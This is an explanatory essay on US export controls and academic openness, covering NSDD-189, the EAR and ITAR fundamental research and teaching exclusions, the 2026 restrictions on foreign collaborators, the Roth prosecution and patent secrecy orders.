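In 1980 the Commerce Department warned the American Vacuum Society, five days before its international meeting on magnetic bubble memory (a form of computer storage), that disclosing technical data to foreign nationals counted as an export, even inside the United States. According to Physics Today's *FBI upsets AVS by arresting East German at meeting*, the penalties could include up to ten years in prison. The society withdrew its invitations to scientists from Hungary, Poland, China and the Soviet Union, and other foreign participants had to sign agreements not to "re-export" what they learned.

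Officials in the Reagan administration were even more alarmed. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), an expert panel's report on the problem, quotes an assistant secretary of commerce who compared Soviet intelligence to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner". Officials believed the US military lead was shrinking in some fields and basic research was getting closer to use in weapons. Companies were also paying for research with both civilian and military uses, such as in microelectronics. The government could not keep that work secret through classification or the terms of its own research contracts, its usual tools.

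The best-known confrontation came in August 1982, at a San Diego symposium of the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers. According to Physics Today, the Commerce Department sent a telegram the night before the symposium began, warning that some talks might violate export rules. Government officials also came to the meeting to warn speakers in person. According to the panel's report, speakers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 planned papers, but a later list in a National Academies volume gives 100 out of 700.

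The papers were unclassified, and most came from government employees or Defense Department-funded projects, so officials could have reviewed them months earlier. Dale Corson, the former Cornell University president who chaired the panel, later wrote in Physics Today that many of the papers now seemed likely to be cleared and published in the proceedings. If so, the government had disrupted a conference to delay information it did not need to keep secret.

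### The Corson report

The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, had sponsored the panel's study. The panel accepted that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of militarily useful American technology. But it found that "very little" of it had come from universities and open scientific communication, and it doubted that the Soviets could quickly turn published science into military gains. It was more concerned about practical know-how, which a visitor could pick up by working on an American project for a long time.

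The National Academies panel recommended leaving university research completely unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all of these criteria:

1. it was developing rapidly and moving quickly from basic science to application;
2. it had direct military uses, or it had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques;
3. its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
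4. the United States was the only source, or any other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

If government-supported research would clearly lead to military products soon, the panel wanted the government to consider classifying it. That left a small "gray area" of research that met all four criteria but did not warrant classification. For this research, the panel would have let the government and the university agree in writing to keep nationals of certain countries off the project. They could also agree to give the funding agency 60 days to request changes to a manuscript, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel did not want officials to use the EAR or ITAR to control gray-area research.

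### What NSDD-189 requires

In April 1985 the administration was still defending its own grey area. That month the Pentagon restricted about 30 papers due to be presented at another optics meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Putting Science in the Dark*.

The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (NSDD-189), dated 21 September 1985, covers basic or applied research "the results of which ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The directive distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results companies or governments ordinarily restrict, and it has no intermediate category.

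Suppose the Navy wants to pay a university to study a new infrared material. Before awarding the grant, the Navy must decide whether to classify the work. If it does, the standard procedures for secret research apply, and many universities would turn the project down. If it doesn't, the researchers can publish, and the Navy cannot demand a veto over their papers merely because a foreign military might find them useful. The Navy must also review its grants periodically, so it can reconsider classification if the research develops in an unexpected direction.

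The directive bars restrictions on the "conduct or reporting" of unclassified research, so it protects the work itself as well as the papers. But it allows restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called this a loophole. The memorandum sent to cabinet officers with the directive stressed that agencies could still control unclassified information if Congress had expressly authorized it.

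Lewis Branscomb, then IBM's chief scientist, welcomed NSDD-189 in Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* but thought its exception for restrictions set by statute needed watching. His examples were the statutes behind the EAR and the ITAR. NSDD-189 therefore did not free a professor from export licensing until the export control agencies wrote the policy into their regulations.

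### From the directive to the regulations

NSDD-189 is a presidential directive, so it directs executive agencies in how to use their existing powers but cannot repeal a statute or stop Congress from passing a new one. COGR, an association of research universities, gives the example of satellites. Although NSDD-189 was in force, Congress moved satellites and related data out of the Commerce Department's control, including research satellites and their scientific instruments. The directive also leaves private sponsors free to insist on secrecy, and a later president can replace it without asking Congress.

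The Commerce Department was already redrafting its rules on research when Branscomb wrote in November 1985. An interagency task force convened by the White House science office had produced most of the draft, which was meant to follow the spirit of NSDD-189.

The current EAR definition keeps the central idea of NSDD-189 but also requires that the researchers have not accepted proprietary or national security restrictions. Unlike the directive's main rule, it does not depend on federal funding. The ITAR's public-domain provision for fundamental research uses similar language but covers only research at accredited US universities and colleges.

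Because the exclusions are now in regulations, they have legal force independent of NSDD-189. If a president revoked the directive, they would remain until BIS and the State Department amended them. The agencies could also use the export control statutes to narrow the exclusions while NSDD-189 was still in effect. That would be hard to reconcile with the directive's policy, but its exception could allow it.

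### The reaffirmations of 2001 and 2010

Universities often cite a letter from Condoleezza Rice, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, as proof that NSDD-189 survived the Cold War. Rice (2001) was replying to Harold Brown, who had passed on a policy council's concerns about export controls and basic research. She strongly supported open research and promised that the administration would follow NSDD-189, but only "in the interim", while it reviewed its export controls.

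*Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, a Congressional Research Service report (Shea, 2003), still described classification as the federal method for limiting the spread of fundamental research results.

The Defense Department went further in a memo of 24 May 2010. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Ashton Carter, then the under secretary responsible for research and procurement, wrote that when national security requires control, "classification is the only appropriate mechanism". Carter also told programme managers not to run unclassified fundamental research in ways that would subject it to other restrictions. *New DOD Guidance on Publication Restrictions*, a notice from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, describes the memo as generally freeing university research from limits on researchers' nationality as well as on publication. Exceptions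 were to be "extremely rare and exceptional".

Carter's memo also had a loophole. NSDD-189 allows restrictions that statutes provide for, and the memo also allowed those that regulations or executive orders require. Read literally, the memo's wording gives the executive branch more room to make exceptions to its own policy.

### JASON and the case for openness

By 2019 the worry was mainly about China. NSF asked JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, whether some fundamental research needed tighter control. For its report, *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), JASON drew on briefings from intelligence and law enforcement officials and reviewed classified evidence as well as public sources.

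JASON found that some researchers had not disclosed foreign commitments and possible conflicts of interest, and that some collaborations were not reciprocal. But it said the scale of the problem was "poorly defined", and that universities and government agencies did not share an understanding of it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, some of what officials had interpreted as theft looked to JASON like ordinary sharing between colleagues.

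JASON's main remedy was disclosure. It wanted universities and NSF to treat a failure to report foreign commitments much like other scientific misconduct. It also advised NSF to support NSDD-189 and to discourage the use of "controlled unclassified information", a label for sensitive but unclassified government information, as a new way to restrict areas of research.

Part of the reasoning was that a rule that drove away foreign students could seriously damage American research, including research that the military needs. Between 1995 and 2015, the number of international full-time graduate students in computer science at US universities rose from 7,883 to 45,970, while the number of US students rose only from 8,627 to 12,539.

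NSF asked JASON for a follow-up, *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), which includes an appendix on whether NSF could use the label to create new controls on fundamental research. In slides on the COGR website, JASON members reaffirmed the 2019 findings and said that openness is "often of net benefit to national security", while acknowledging that China had become a peer competitor and that academic research was moving closer to applications.

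### The case against working with Chinese institutions

Critics argue that the United States is paying for research that strengthens a rival's armed forces. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said in a press statement that collaboration with entities linked to the Chinese Communist Party and military presents "undeniable national security risks" (*Moolenaar*, 2026). The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) also argues that some foreign governments exploit open research to avoid paying for their own.

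These critics have a stronger case than officials had in 1982 in one respect. The Corson panel doubted that the Soviet Union could make quick military use of American science, and it would be hard to be as confident about China today. But the panel also valued what Americans learned from Soviet scientists, and Americans now have much more to learn from Chinese ones. *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) quotes experts as saying that the "steady erosion" of research ties harms both countries. Neither argument includes a measure of how much knowledge the United States gains or loses overall through openness, so the dispute is still largely a matter of judgement.

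### New limits on collaborators

Congress has acted mainly through defence funding. Section 1286 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019 led the Pentagon to list foreign institutions it considers a security problem. Military Times' *Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions* (2026) puts the fiscal 2025 list at 130 organisations in China, Russia and Iran. According to the Association of American Universities, the fiscal 2025 act bars the Pentagon from funding universities that collaborate on fundamental research with listed institutions. The fiscal 2026 act extends the funding requirements.

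On 17 August 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced that it had ordered 30 academic institutions to audit their ties with listed entities. They had until 31 August to report. To stay eligible for federal research funding, they had to assess whether those ties exposed sensitive or export-controlled research and end problematic partnerships. Physics World's *US orders universities to audit foreign research ties* names Harvard, MIT and Cornell among the recipients. By October institutions were cutting foreign ties to comply, according to Peck's *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026).

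NSF announced a broader ban in a letter of 8 July 2026. The ban draws on 12 government lists, according to Ohio State University's summary for its researchers, *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. It would bar senior researchers on an NSF award from collaborating with a listed entity on the funded project, and from holding a position there or accepting its research support during the award. The letter only announced the policy, which NSF intended to apply from 1 October, according to the University of Rochester's *NSF policy restricting collaborations with certain foreign entities* (2026).

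NSF had previously judged such collaborations case by case (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). The new ban would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions and their employees, according to a *Science* report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*.

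The White House strategy of August 2026 takes a similar approach. It calls for a ban on fundamental research funding to "high-risk entities", including listed Chinese military companies, and for automated vetting of research proposals. Its research security measures do not include approval before publication, and it says that American research "remains open". Moolenaar has also introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), a bill to prohibit certain federally funded collaborations.

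### Have the new rules changed NSDD-189?

None of these measures revokes or amends NSDD-189 or makes unclassified results secret. An American team with an NSF grant can still publish its work on a new battery material, and a scientist at a listed Chinese university can still read the paper, but the team could not run the experiments jointly with that university under the grant.

This division makes some sense as security policy. A funding agency can do little to stop a foreign laboratory from reading an open journal, but it can stop paying for a partnership that would also give the laboratory training, unpublished data or practical advice. The Corson panel was also concerned about know-how, but its remedy covered only the few technologies that met all four criteria. The NSF ban depends on who the partner is and applies to harmless subjects as well as dangerous ones.

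It is harder to say whether the new rules are consistent with NSDD-189. Choosing collaborators is part of how scientists conduct research, and the directive bars restrictions on "conduct" as well as on reporting. The Pentagon has a good answer, because Congress has restricted its funding by statute and the directive makes an exception for statutes.

NSF's position depends on its legal authority for the ban. It could argue that it is only choosing what to fund, although the limits on outside positions and research support apply beyond the funded project. It could also rely on a general power to set grant conditions, but that is not obviously the kind of express authority over unclassified information that the 1985 cover memorandum refers to. A university would probably struggle to enforce NSDD-189 in court, since such directives generally instruct agencies without giving outsiders a right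 to sue.

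## Which research and teaching are excluded, and how is the exclusion lost?

Whether a university needs an export licence to share its results depends on the fundamental research exclusions in the EAR and the ITAR, not on the 2026 funding rules, which limit whom it may work with. The EAR exclusion, unlike the ITAR one, covers research anywhere, including at companies, if the researchers intend to publish and are free to do so. Both regimes also exclude ordinary teaching, although the ITAR can still require approval for training foreigners on a weapon.

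### The test in section 734.8

Section 734.8 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, excludes technology and software that come from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. It defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers normally publish and share widely with others in their field. Work does not count if the researchers have agreed to limits on it that protect trade secrets or national security.

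For research of that kind, a researcher can apply the section by asking:

1. Did the technology or software come out of the research, or did someone supply it to the researchers?
2. Do the researchers intend to publish it?
3. Are they free to publish it?

If the material fails the test and no other exclusion applies, it is subject to the EAR, though it may not need a licence.

Section 734.8(b) treats results as intended for publication "to the extent that the researchers are free to publish" them, so a team with no manuscript or journal in mind can still qualify for the exclusion. But a result becomes subject to the EAR once a researcher, university or company decides to withhold it as restricted or proprietary, even if the team was free to publish it and no sponsor asked for secrecy.

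The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in its 2016 questions and answers that a decision to withhold material from publication affects only that material, and only later exports of it. Suppose a team publishes a laser's design but keeps the alignment procedure secret. The procedure becomes subject to the EAR, while the design remains excluded. Emails the team has already sent to Brazil about the procedure do not become violations, but the next one may need a licence. BIS applies the same rule to scientists who leave a method out of a paper because they think it is dangerous. They may be surprised that withholding the method brings it under export control, but this is sensible because the method is now a secret worth protecting.

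The present definition of fundamental research dates from 2016. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had suggested the phrase "non-proprietary research", but twenty commenters objected, mostly because they found it vague. BIS reports that thirty-two commenters also objected to a draft that covered only "technology", arguing that scientists can write up findings in computer language as well as in ordinary prose. BIS added software throughout the section, so a team that plans to release its code with its paper can usually treat both alike, although encryption code has its own rule.

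As long as results meet the test, the EAR do not restrict whom the researchers tell before publication. In an example from the questions and answers of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a professor wants to describe unpublished work on advanced ceramics to a visiting Chinese expert. BIS replies that the professor probably does not need a licence, but should assume that the visitor will be "debriefed later about anything of potential military value". The answer is the same if they talk in China. The exclusion also applies to work with partners on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that face extra licence requirements. BIS says that those requirements cannot apply to a collaboration limited to fundamental research. A project that NSF would refuse to fund because of its Chinese partner could therefore be lawful under the EAR with other funding.

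### Which reviews are harmless?

Sponsors often ask to see a paper before the authors submit it. Whether this review affects the exclusion depends on what the sponsor is looking for and what it can do if it finds it.

Section 734.8(b) allows a review solely to protect patent rights, if it delays publication only temporarily. It also allows a sponsor to check that a paper does not accidentally disclose the sponsor's proprietary information. In both cases the researchers remain free to publish what they discovered. The section sets no maximum length for a patent review. Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research*, a guide for its staff, accepts the time needed to file a patent application but treats a general right to hold a paper "pending review" as a restriction.

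The Bureau of Industry and Security says that research stops being fundamental if the sponsor will use its review to consider whether to keep the new results as trade secrets, even if it would need the researcher's voluntary cooperation to do so. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* also warns its researchers about "side deals", such as a confidentiality agreement that a professor signs with a sponsor separately from the research contract. A university office that has negotiated a contract without restrictions may not know about these deals.

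The loss need not be permanent. If the restriction expires or the sponsor lifts it, the results qualify again.

Government sponsors' "specific national security controls" can include a right to refuse publication, limits on sharing drafts with foreigners, or a ban on foreign participants. Universities generally consider the exclusion lost if research is subject to any such term. Florida International University, for example, treats a sponsor's right to choose researchers by nationality as disqualifying.

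The EAR are less strict. Under a note to section 734.8, results of US government-funded research can still qualify if the team has satisfied all the government's controls and is then free to publish. In one of BIS's examples, the Defense Department has 90 days to review papers and must approve any foreign national who joins the project. BIS says that researchers who follow those terms need not worry about violating the EAR. If researchers break the terms by sending unpublished results abroad, the export is subject to the EAR and could lead to criminal penalties as well as a contract dispute. A general reminder in the contract that export laws apply, or that the government may classify the work, does not count as a specific control.

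A researcher who breaks a contract's secrecy clause by publishing the results openly does not violate the EAR, which do not restrict publication, but may face penalties under other laws. Privately sending the same results to one colleague abroad may violate the EAR, even though it reaches far fewer people. The rule makes sense only because BIS has chosen not to use export licensing to enforce secrecy clauses against publication.

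Unclassified research that fails the section 734.8 test remains subject to the EAR. For that reason, the Bureau of Industry and Security rejected as "incorrect" a commenter's 2015 claim that classification is the only way to restrict government-funded research. The Pentagon's 2010 memo had made much the same claim.

### Inputs and equipment

The exclusion covers what researchers produce, but not everything they use. If a company lends a university team its confidential chip designs for use in fundamental research, the exclusion does not cover the designs.

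In 2015 BIS proposed a note saying that "inputs" such as information, equipment and software were not research results unless they came from earlier fundamental research. Six commenters said this arbitrarily narrowed the policy in NSDD-189. BIS replaced the note with a shorter one, which says only that the exclusion does not apply to technology or software subject to the EAR that is released for use in conducting fundamental research.

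A sponsor can avoid the problem by letting the team publish the information. The EAR's provision on unpublished manuscripts, in the eCFR, also covers material that a sponsor gives to researchers conducting fundamental research, if the material is meant for publication. BIS gives the example of a company that wants to share proprietary information with a university group that includes a Chinese scientist. If the university may freely publish the information, the EAR do not apply. If the parties have agreed to keep it secret, the company must find out before the transfer whether it needs a licence.

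Physical items stay controlled even if a research team plans to publish its results. BIS gives the example of a joint British and American university project on how Marburg virus spreads. The universities can exchange methods and findings without a licence, and foreign nationals can work in the American laboratory, but sending virus samples to Britain requires a licence.

In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security told universities that a foreign graduate student does not need a licence merely to be in a laboratory with controlled equipment. Whether a licence is needed depends on what technology the student receives. The EAR define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and information must ordinarily cover all six to count as "use" technology. Showing a student only how to operate a machine therefore does not usually release controlled "use" technology.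 However, some entries on the Commerce Control List cover fewer than six, so the university has to check the entry for the machine.

### Universities, companies and the ITAR

The EAR used to sort research by institution. The older text in COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001) had separate paragraphs for universities, federal laboratories and businesses, and university research "normally" counted as fundamental. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Information resulting from fundamental research* treated work done outside these institutions as corporate research.

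In 2016 BIS merged these provisions into a single test for company and university research. The main remnant of the old provisions lets scientists at federal agencies and federally funded research centres use their institution's own system for reviewing releases. Eleven commenters wanted BIS to keep the sentence presuming that university research is fundamental. BIS said that the presumption still exists but left the sentence out because the presumption cannot change the result. Research at either a university or a company is subject to the EAR if it fails the test and not if it passes.

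The ITAR provision, section 120.34(a)(8) of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Public domain*), still applies only to accredited US universities and colleges. A university in Toronto cannot use it, and neither can a company laboratory, however openly the laboratory works.

The ITAR provision is also stricter about conditions. University research loses its status if the university or its researchers accept "other restrictions on publication", or if the US government funds the work and specific access and dissemination controls apply to the results. The provision does not list harmless reviews. A short patent review probably does not meaningfully restrict publication, but a university has to argue that point under the ITAR, whereas the EAR expressly provide for it. The ITAR also have no equivalent of the EAR note that lets government-funded results qualify when the team has complied with all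 the controls.

The wording of section 120.34 also leaves doubt about whether university research qualifies before publication. The better reading is that the research route protects open university research while the work is still going on, because it refers to results that researchers "ordinarily" publish and would add little if it covered only papers already in journals and libraries. The doubt arises because the section's opening words, "which is published", govern all eight routes and, read strictly, would cover research results only after publication.

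### Three laser projects

A professor and her students are developing a better way to steer the beam of a high-power industrial laser. One student is Chinese, and the professor wants to compare results with a scientist visiting from Vietnam. In this example, sending unpublished technology of this kind to either country would require a licence.

**An open university study.** A foundation pays for the study and lets the team decide what to publish. The team plans to publish everything of interest. The results are outside the EAR, so the student can work on them and the professor can discuss them with her visitor. If the professor borrows a manufacturer's secret design for the laser, that design remains subject to the EAR. She would need to keep it from the student and the visitor or find out whether a licence is necessary.

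Even if the work produced technical data for a laser weapon, the ITAR exclusion could still apply, because this is open research at an accredited American university. In practice, a military sponsor would probably add restrictions, which would end the exclusion.

If a laser manufacturer pays the same team to do the same study, under a contract that lets it withhold any result it wants to keep as a trade secret, the team is no longer free to publish, so its results are subject to the EAR as they emerge. The university needs to deal with the Chinese student's access before the work starts, because sharing each new result with the student could be a deemed export. If the manufacturer later clears a paper in full and the team intends to publish it, the technology in the paper is no longer subject to the EAR.

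The university could avoid this by negotiating a clause that gives the manufacturer 60 days to file patents and remove its own confidential data. This would provide most of the protection a sponsor can reasonably ask for, and the results would stay outside the EAR. However, the manufacturer could not choose to keep a discovery secret.

A manufacturer may do the research itself, with its scientists planning to publish the results in a journal. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers a nearly identical case, in which a company scientist working on high-powered lasers wants to talk to a Vietnamese colleague. If the company reviews the work only for patents and for proprietary information it gave the scientist, the research may count as fundamental. If the company can use the review to withhold the results, they are subject to the EAR. The conversation can go ahead before the paper is published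 once the company has cleared everything the scientist wants to share, provided the scientist intends to publish it.

Most companies reserve the right to keep discoveries secret, so their research often becomes excluded only once they clear it for publication. A company that wants the exclusion earlier would do well to record its decision to publish and what its reviewers may remove. The same questions arise at AI companies that publish some of their research. Under the ITAR, a company would need another route to the exclusion, such as government approval for public release.

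### A professor who was not free to publish

John Reece Roth, an electrical engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, went to prison over research he hoped to publish. He was an expert on plasma, an electrically charged gas, and partly owned a Knoxville company called Atmospheric Glow Technologies. In 2004 the company won an Air Force contract to develop plasma devices that could steer small military drones. Roth worked on the project as a consultant, and a second contract brought the work into his university laboratory.

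The second contract and Roth's subcontract incorporated rules that barred foreign nationals from the project, according to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Roth* (Martin, 2011). Prosecutors stressed in the *Government's Trial Brief* (Dedrick, Theodore and Mackie) that the clause on export-controlled data was directly above the signatures, including Roth's. Roth nevertheless had a Chinese graduate student, Xin Dai, work on the project. Dai at first worked separately from the controlled data but eventually received weekly reports containing it.

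In May 2006, Roth asked the university about replacing Dai with an Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar. He told the export control officer that the project was military but that its subject was in the public domain. She concluded that the data was controlled and warned him not to take any of it on an upcoming trip to China. He took a printed project report and more files on a flash drive and a laptop. While there, he had Dai send a draft paper containing project data to a Chinese professor's email address.

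The draft paper shows most clearly why intending to publish is not enough. Roth was considering submitting it for publication, but his dean told him he needed the university's approval to present Dai's results, which he never got. In 2007 he emailed the paper to Nourgostar anyway.

A jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, fifteen illegal exports and wire fraud. The Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison* reports a sentence of 48 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions in 2011.

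The court did not rule on how far the fundamental research exclusion extends, because the appeal was decided on other grounds. Roth argued that the data did not yet relate to a weapon, because the next tests would use a commercial aircraft. Martin rejected this, holding that the controls apply to every stage of a defence project. The court also held that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The repeated warnings made it much easier to prove he knew he was breaking the law.

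The exclusion would have been hard to claim under the text of section 120.34 because the government was funding the project and the contract controlled who could see the results, not because the subject was plasma physics. Roth had already published on how plasma devices affect airflow. The charges concerned this project's data and equipment, and the prosecutors' brief does not base any of the charges it explains on his Shanghai lecture about controlling aircraft with plasma.

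### Teaching advanced subjects

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes catalogue courses and teaching laboratories at academic institutions from the EAR, and does not mention how advanced the course is or who attends. The Research Foundation for SUNY's *Export Control Exclusions and Exceptions* describes the EAR as focusing on the venue and the ITAR as focusing on the subject matter.

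The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the exclusion broadly. A professor can teach a graduate course on designing and manufacturing very high-speed integrated circuits to foreign students without a licence, even if exporting the technology to their home countries would require one. The professor can also discuss unpublished laboratory results, including those from government-funded research, and can teach the course at a foreign university. But the professor is still bound by any promise of secrecy in a grant or contract.

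Read literally, this means a result could be controlled when the professor explains it to a foreign assistant in the research laboratory, but uncontrolled when she explains it to the same person in a catalogue course. This distinction is hard to justify by the sensitivity of the information, but it spares universities from checking every lecture against the Commerce Control List and every student's nationality, which would be unworkable for a large engineering school.

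The exclusion still has limits. SUNY warns that it may not cover information taught in class if the teacher passes that information to a foreign national outside class. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga tells students that thesis and final-project research must meet the fundamental research test. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Export controls and educational information* lists encryption as an exception under the EAR, which became an issue when law professor Peter Junger wanted to teach a course involving encryption software.

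A company's training course does not qualify, because a business is not an academic institution. BIS's example is a machine-tool maker that teaches proprietary courses on design and manufacture. Its classes might still count as an open conference if all interested and technically qualified people could attend and the fee reasonably reflected the cost of holding them, but a manufacturer that charges for trade secrets is unlikely to want those terms.

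### "Commonly taught"

The ITAR exclusion, in eCFR, covers only general principles that are "commonly taught". A professor can explain how air flows over a wing or how a feedback loop keeps a rocket upright. The exclusion does not cover the control settings for a particular missile, even if the professor teaches them in a catalogue course, because they are not general principles and universities do not commonly teach them.

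Many cases are less clear, because the definition does not specify how many universities must teach a principle before it is common, or how a new one gets into the classroom. A professor who has just worked out a general method for guiding aircraft may be the only person teaching it. She might rely on the fundamental research exclusion instead, if the work was open.

The 2015 wording that 27 commenters opposed would have required information to meet both the ITAR's condition about subject and the EAR's condition about venue. A course on the latest chip-making methods would have met the venue condition but perhaps not the subject condition. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), some commenters suggested requiring only one of the two, which would have made the exclusion broader than either regime's existing rule. BIS restored its old wording instead, so the two regimes still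 apply different conditions.

### When teaching becomes a defence service

Even if information meets an ITAR exclusion, an American might not be allowed to use it to train someone. Under the definition in eCFR's *Defense service*, training foreign persons on a defence article is a defence service, whether the training takes place in the United States or abroad. Military training of foreign forces also counts, including training by correspondence course.

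The ITAR's definition of technical data excludes general principles and public-domain information, but its definition of a defence service has no such exclusions. Under section 124.1, as reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, a defence service therefore requires approval even if all the information behind it is in the public domain.

An American engineer needs the State Department's approval to teach a foreign company's staff how to design a missile's fins, even if the engineer uses only library books. A licence to export technical data would not be enough, because under section 125.1 (eCFR) such a licence does not authorise technical assistance without separate approval.

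One reason to control the help separately is that a good teacher chooses what matters, corrects mistakes and answers questions about the student's own design, which a library cannot do. But it is hard to decide when a university course becomes assistance with a weapon. A general course on aerodynamics is not aimed at designing any defence article, even if a student later joins a missile company, while a private workshop built around that company's missile plainly is. A graduate seminar in which foreign students redesign a published military drone as an exercise falls in between, and the definition gives the professor little guidance.

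*Exemptions for training and military service*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets an American teach basic operation and maintenance of a defence article without a technical assistance agreement, the usual form of approval, if the article has been lawfully exported to the same recipient. For example, if an allied air force has bought an American radar, an instructor can show its crew how to run it and keep it working. The exemption does not cover intermediate and depot-level maintenance, which are more advanced, although there are wider exemptions for NATO countries, Australia, Japan and Sweden.

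Roth's case included training of this kind. His laboratory had a "force stand", which the company had built under the Air Force contract to measure the force the plasma devices produced. According to Dedrick and colleagues, one count charged him with exporting a defence service because Dai, under Roth's supervision, routinely used the stand to test and improve the devices. Another count concerned a laboratory tour during Roth's plasma seminar, on which Nourgostar received a detailed explanation of how the stand worked. Both students were in Knoxville at the time.

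## Do patents make an invention public, and when can the government stop them?

Neither the EAR nor the ITAR controls information disclosed in a patent. The government can stop a patent from disclosing an invention under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets defence agencies have the patent withheld and the inventor ordered to keep the invention secret. These orders apply only to inventions in patent applications, so an inventor who publishes and never applies for a patent does not face one.

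### What a patent frees

Section 734.10 of the EAR (BIS, *Patents and standards-related activity*) excludes technology "contained in" a patent or an open (published) patent application available at any patent office. The corresponding ITAR provision mentions only patents, so the State Department could argue that a published application does not qualify until the patent is granted. The applicant could reply that a government agency screened the application and released it, which looks much like the government-approved release that the ITAR also recognizes.

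Both exclusions cover only what the document discloses. Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that US law requires a patent to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. A manufacturer usually knows much more than the patent has to disclose. Suppose a company patents a bearing for a controlled machine tool. The patent gives the bearing's shape, its alloy and a way to make it, and anyone can send a copy of the patent to India. But it omits the furnace settings that the company found through two years of trial and error, and emailing those to an Indian supplier may still need a licence.

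Even so, a patent can reveal far more than the product does. In 1950 a Navy patent lawyer told Congress that he could give anyone a barrel of the Navy's wartime hull paint and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time. A patent application for the paint, he said, "is a book which tells the complete story". *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a critical study of the Act by the House Committee on Government Operations (1980), recounts his remarks.

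### Filing abroad

An inventor who wants patents in several countries has to send unpublished technology to foreign patent offices. Under section 184 of the patent statute, anyone who made an invention in the United States needs a foreign filing licence from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) before applying abroad, unless a US application has been on file for six months.

Most inventors do not have to request a foreign filing licence separately, because the Patent Office treats a US application as a request for one, according to USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026). Those who want to file abroad first can petition for a licence. An inventor who files abroad without one can lose the US patent, although the Patent Office can grant a retroactive licence if the inventor did so in error.

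The EAR exclude a patent application once the Patent Office has authorised its filing abroad. They also exclude an application sent abroad for an inventor's signature, if it is sent before the US filing or within six months after it. Neither provision applies if a US company emails an unpublished description of controlled technology to a drafting firm in India just to prepare its US application, so the company may need an export licence.

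### From application to secrecy order

Patent Office staff with security clearances check each application against lists of sensitive subjects that the defence agencies supply. If disclosing a private invention might harm national security, the office shows the application to the agencies concerned. The House committee reported that in fiscal 1979 the office received 107,409 applications, referred 4,829 and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of those 243 applications, 200 were already marked as classified when they arrived.

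The defence agency decides whether an invention must be kept secret. Under section 181 of the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Commissioner of Patents must issue a secrecy order if the agency's head believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". The Patent Office can point out that the invention is already public, but it cannot overrule the agency. If the government has a property interest in the invention, the interested agency can request an order by meeting a lower standard, that disclosure "might" be detrimental.

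USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022) describes three types of order:

- **Type I** covers critical technology with military or space uses. It aims to prevent unlawful exports while leaving the owner as free as possible to use the technology. The owner can also seek patents in certain allied countries.
- **Type II** covers classified or classifiable information whose owner has a security agreement with the Defense Department. The owner must handle it like other classified material.
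- **Type III** covers everything else, and forbids disclosure to anyone without written consent. It often comes with a permit that relaxes this.

A secrecy order covers the invention itself, including details that the inventor left out of the application. An order on the bearing could therefore restrict the company's furnace settings, even though a patent would not free them from export controls. Withdrawing the application does not end the order.

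A secrecy order can also change an invention's status under export control law. The ITAR definition of technical data in eCFR includes information under a secrecy order, so an order on a civilian solar cell could bring its unpublished design under the ITAR. The EAR excludes patents from its controls, but not one "covered by an invention secrecy order", according to BIS. The ITAR definition leaves out public-domain information, however, so an order on an invention already in the public domain should not turn it into technical data.

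### Renewal, penalties and compensation

A secrecy order lasts for up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed any number of times. Orders in force during a war or a declared national emergency can last longer without review. The national emergency that President Truman declared in 1950 kept such orders in force until March 1979. In 1980, according to the House committee, a patent application filed in 1933 was still under an order issued in 1947.

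An inventor who wilfully breaks a secrecy order faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The Patent Office can also declare the invention abandoned, in which case the inventor forfeits all claims against the government based on it.

An inventor who thinks a secrecy order is a mistake can petition the Patent Office, which passes the petition to the defence agency that wanted the order. If the petition fails, the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Only three appeals reached the Secretary between 1958 and 1980, and each order ended before the Secretary ruled.

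The inventor can claim compensation from the agency once the Patent Office confirms that only the order is holding up the patent. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers just, and the inventor can sue for more. The inventor can instead wait for the patent and then sue.

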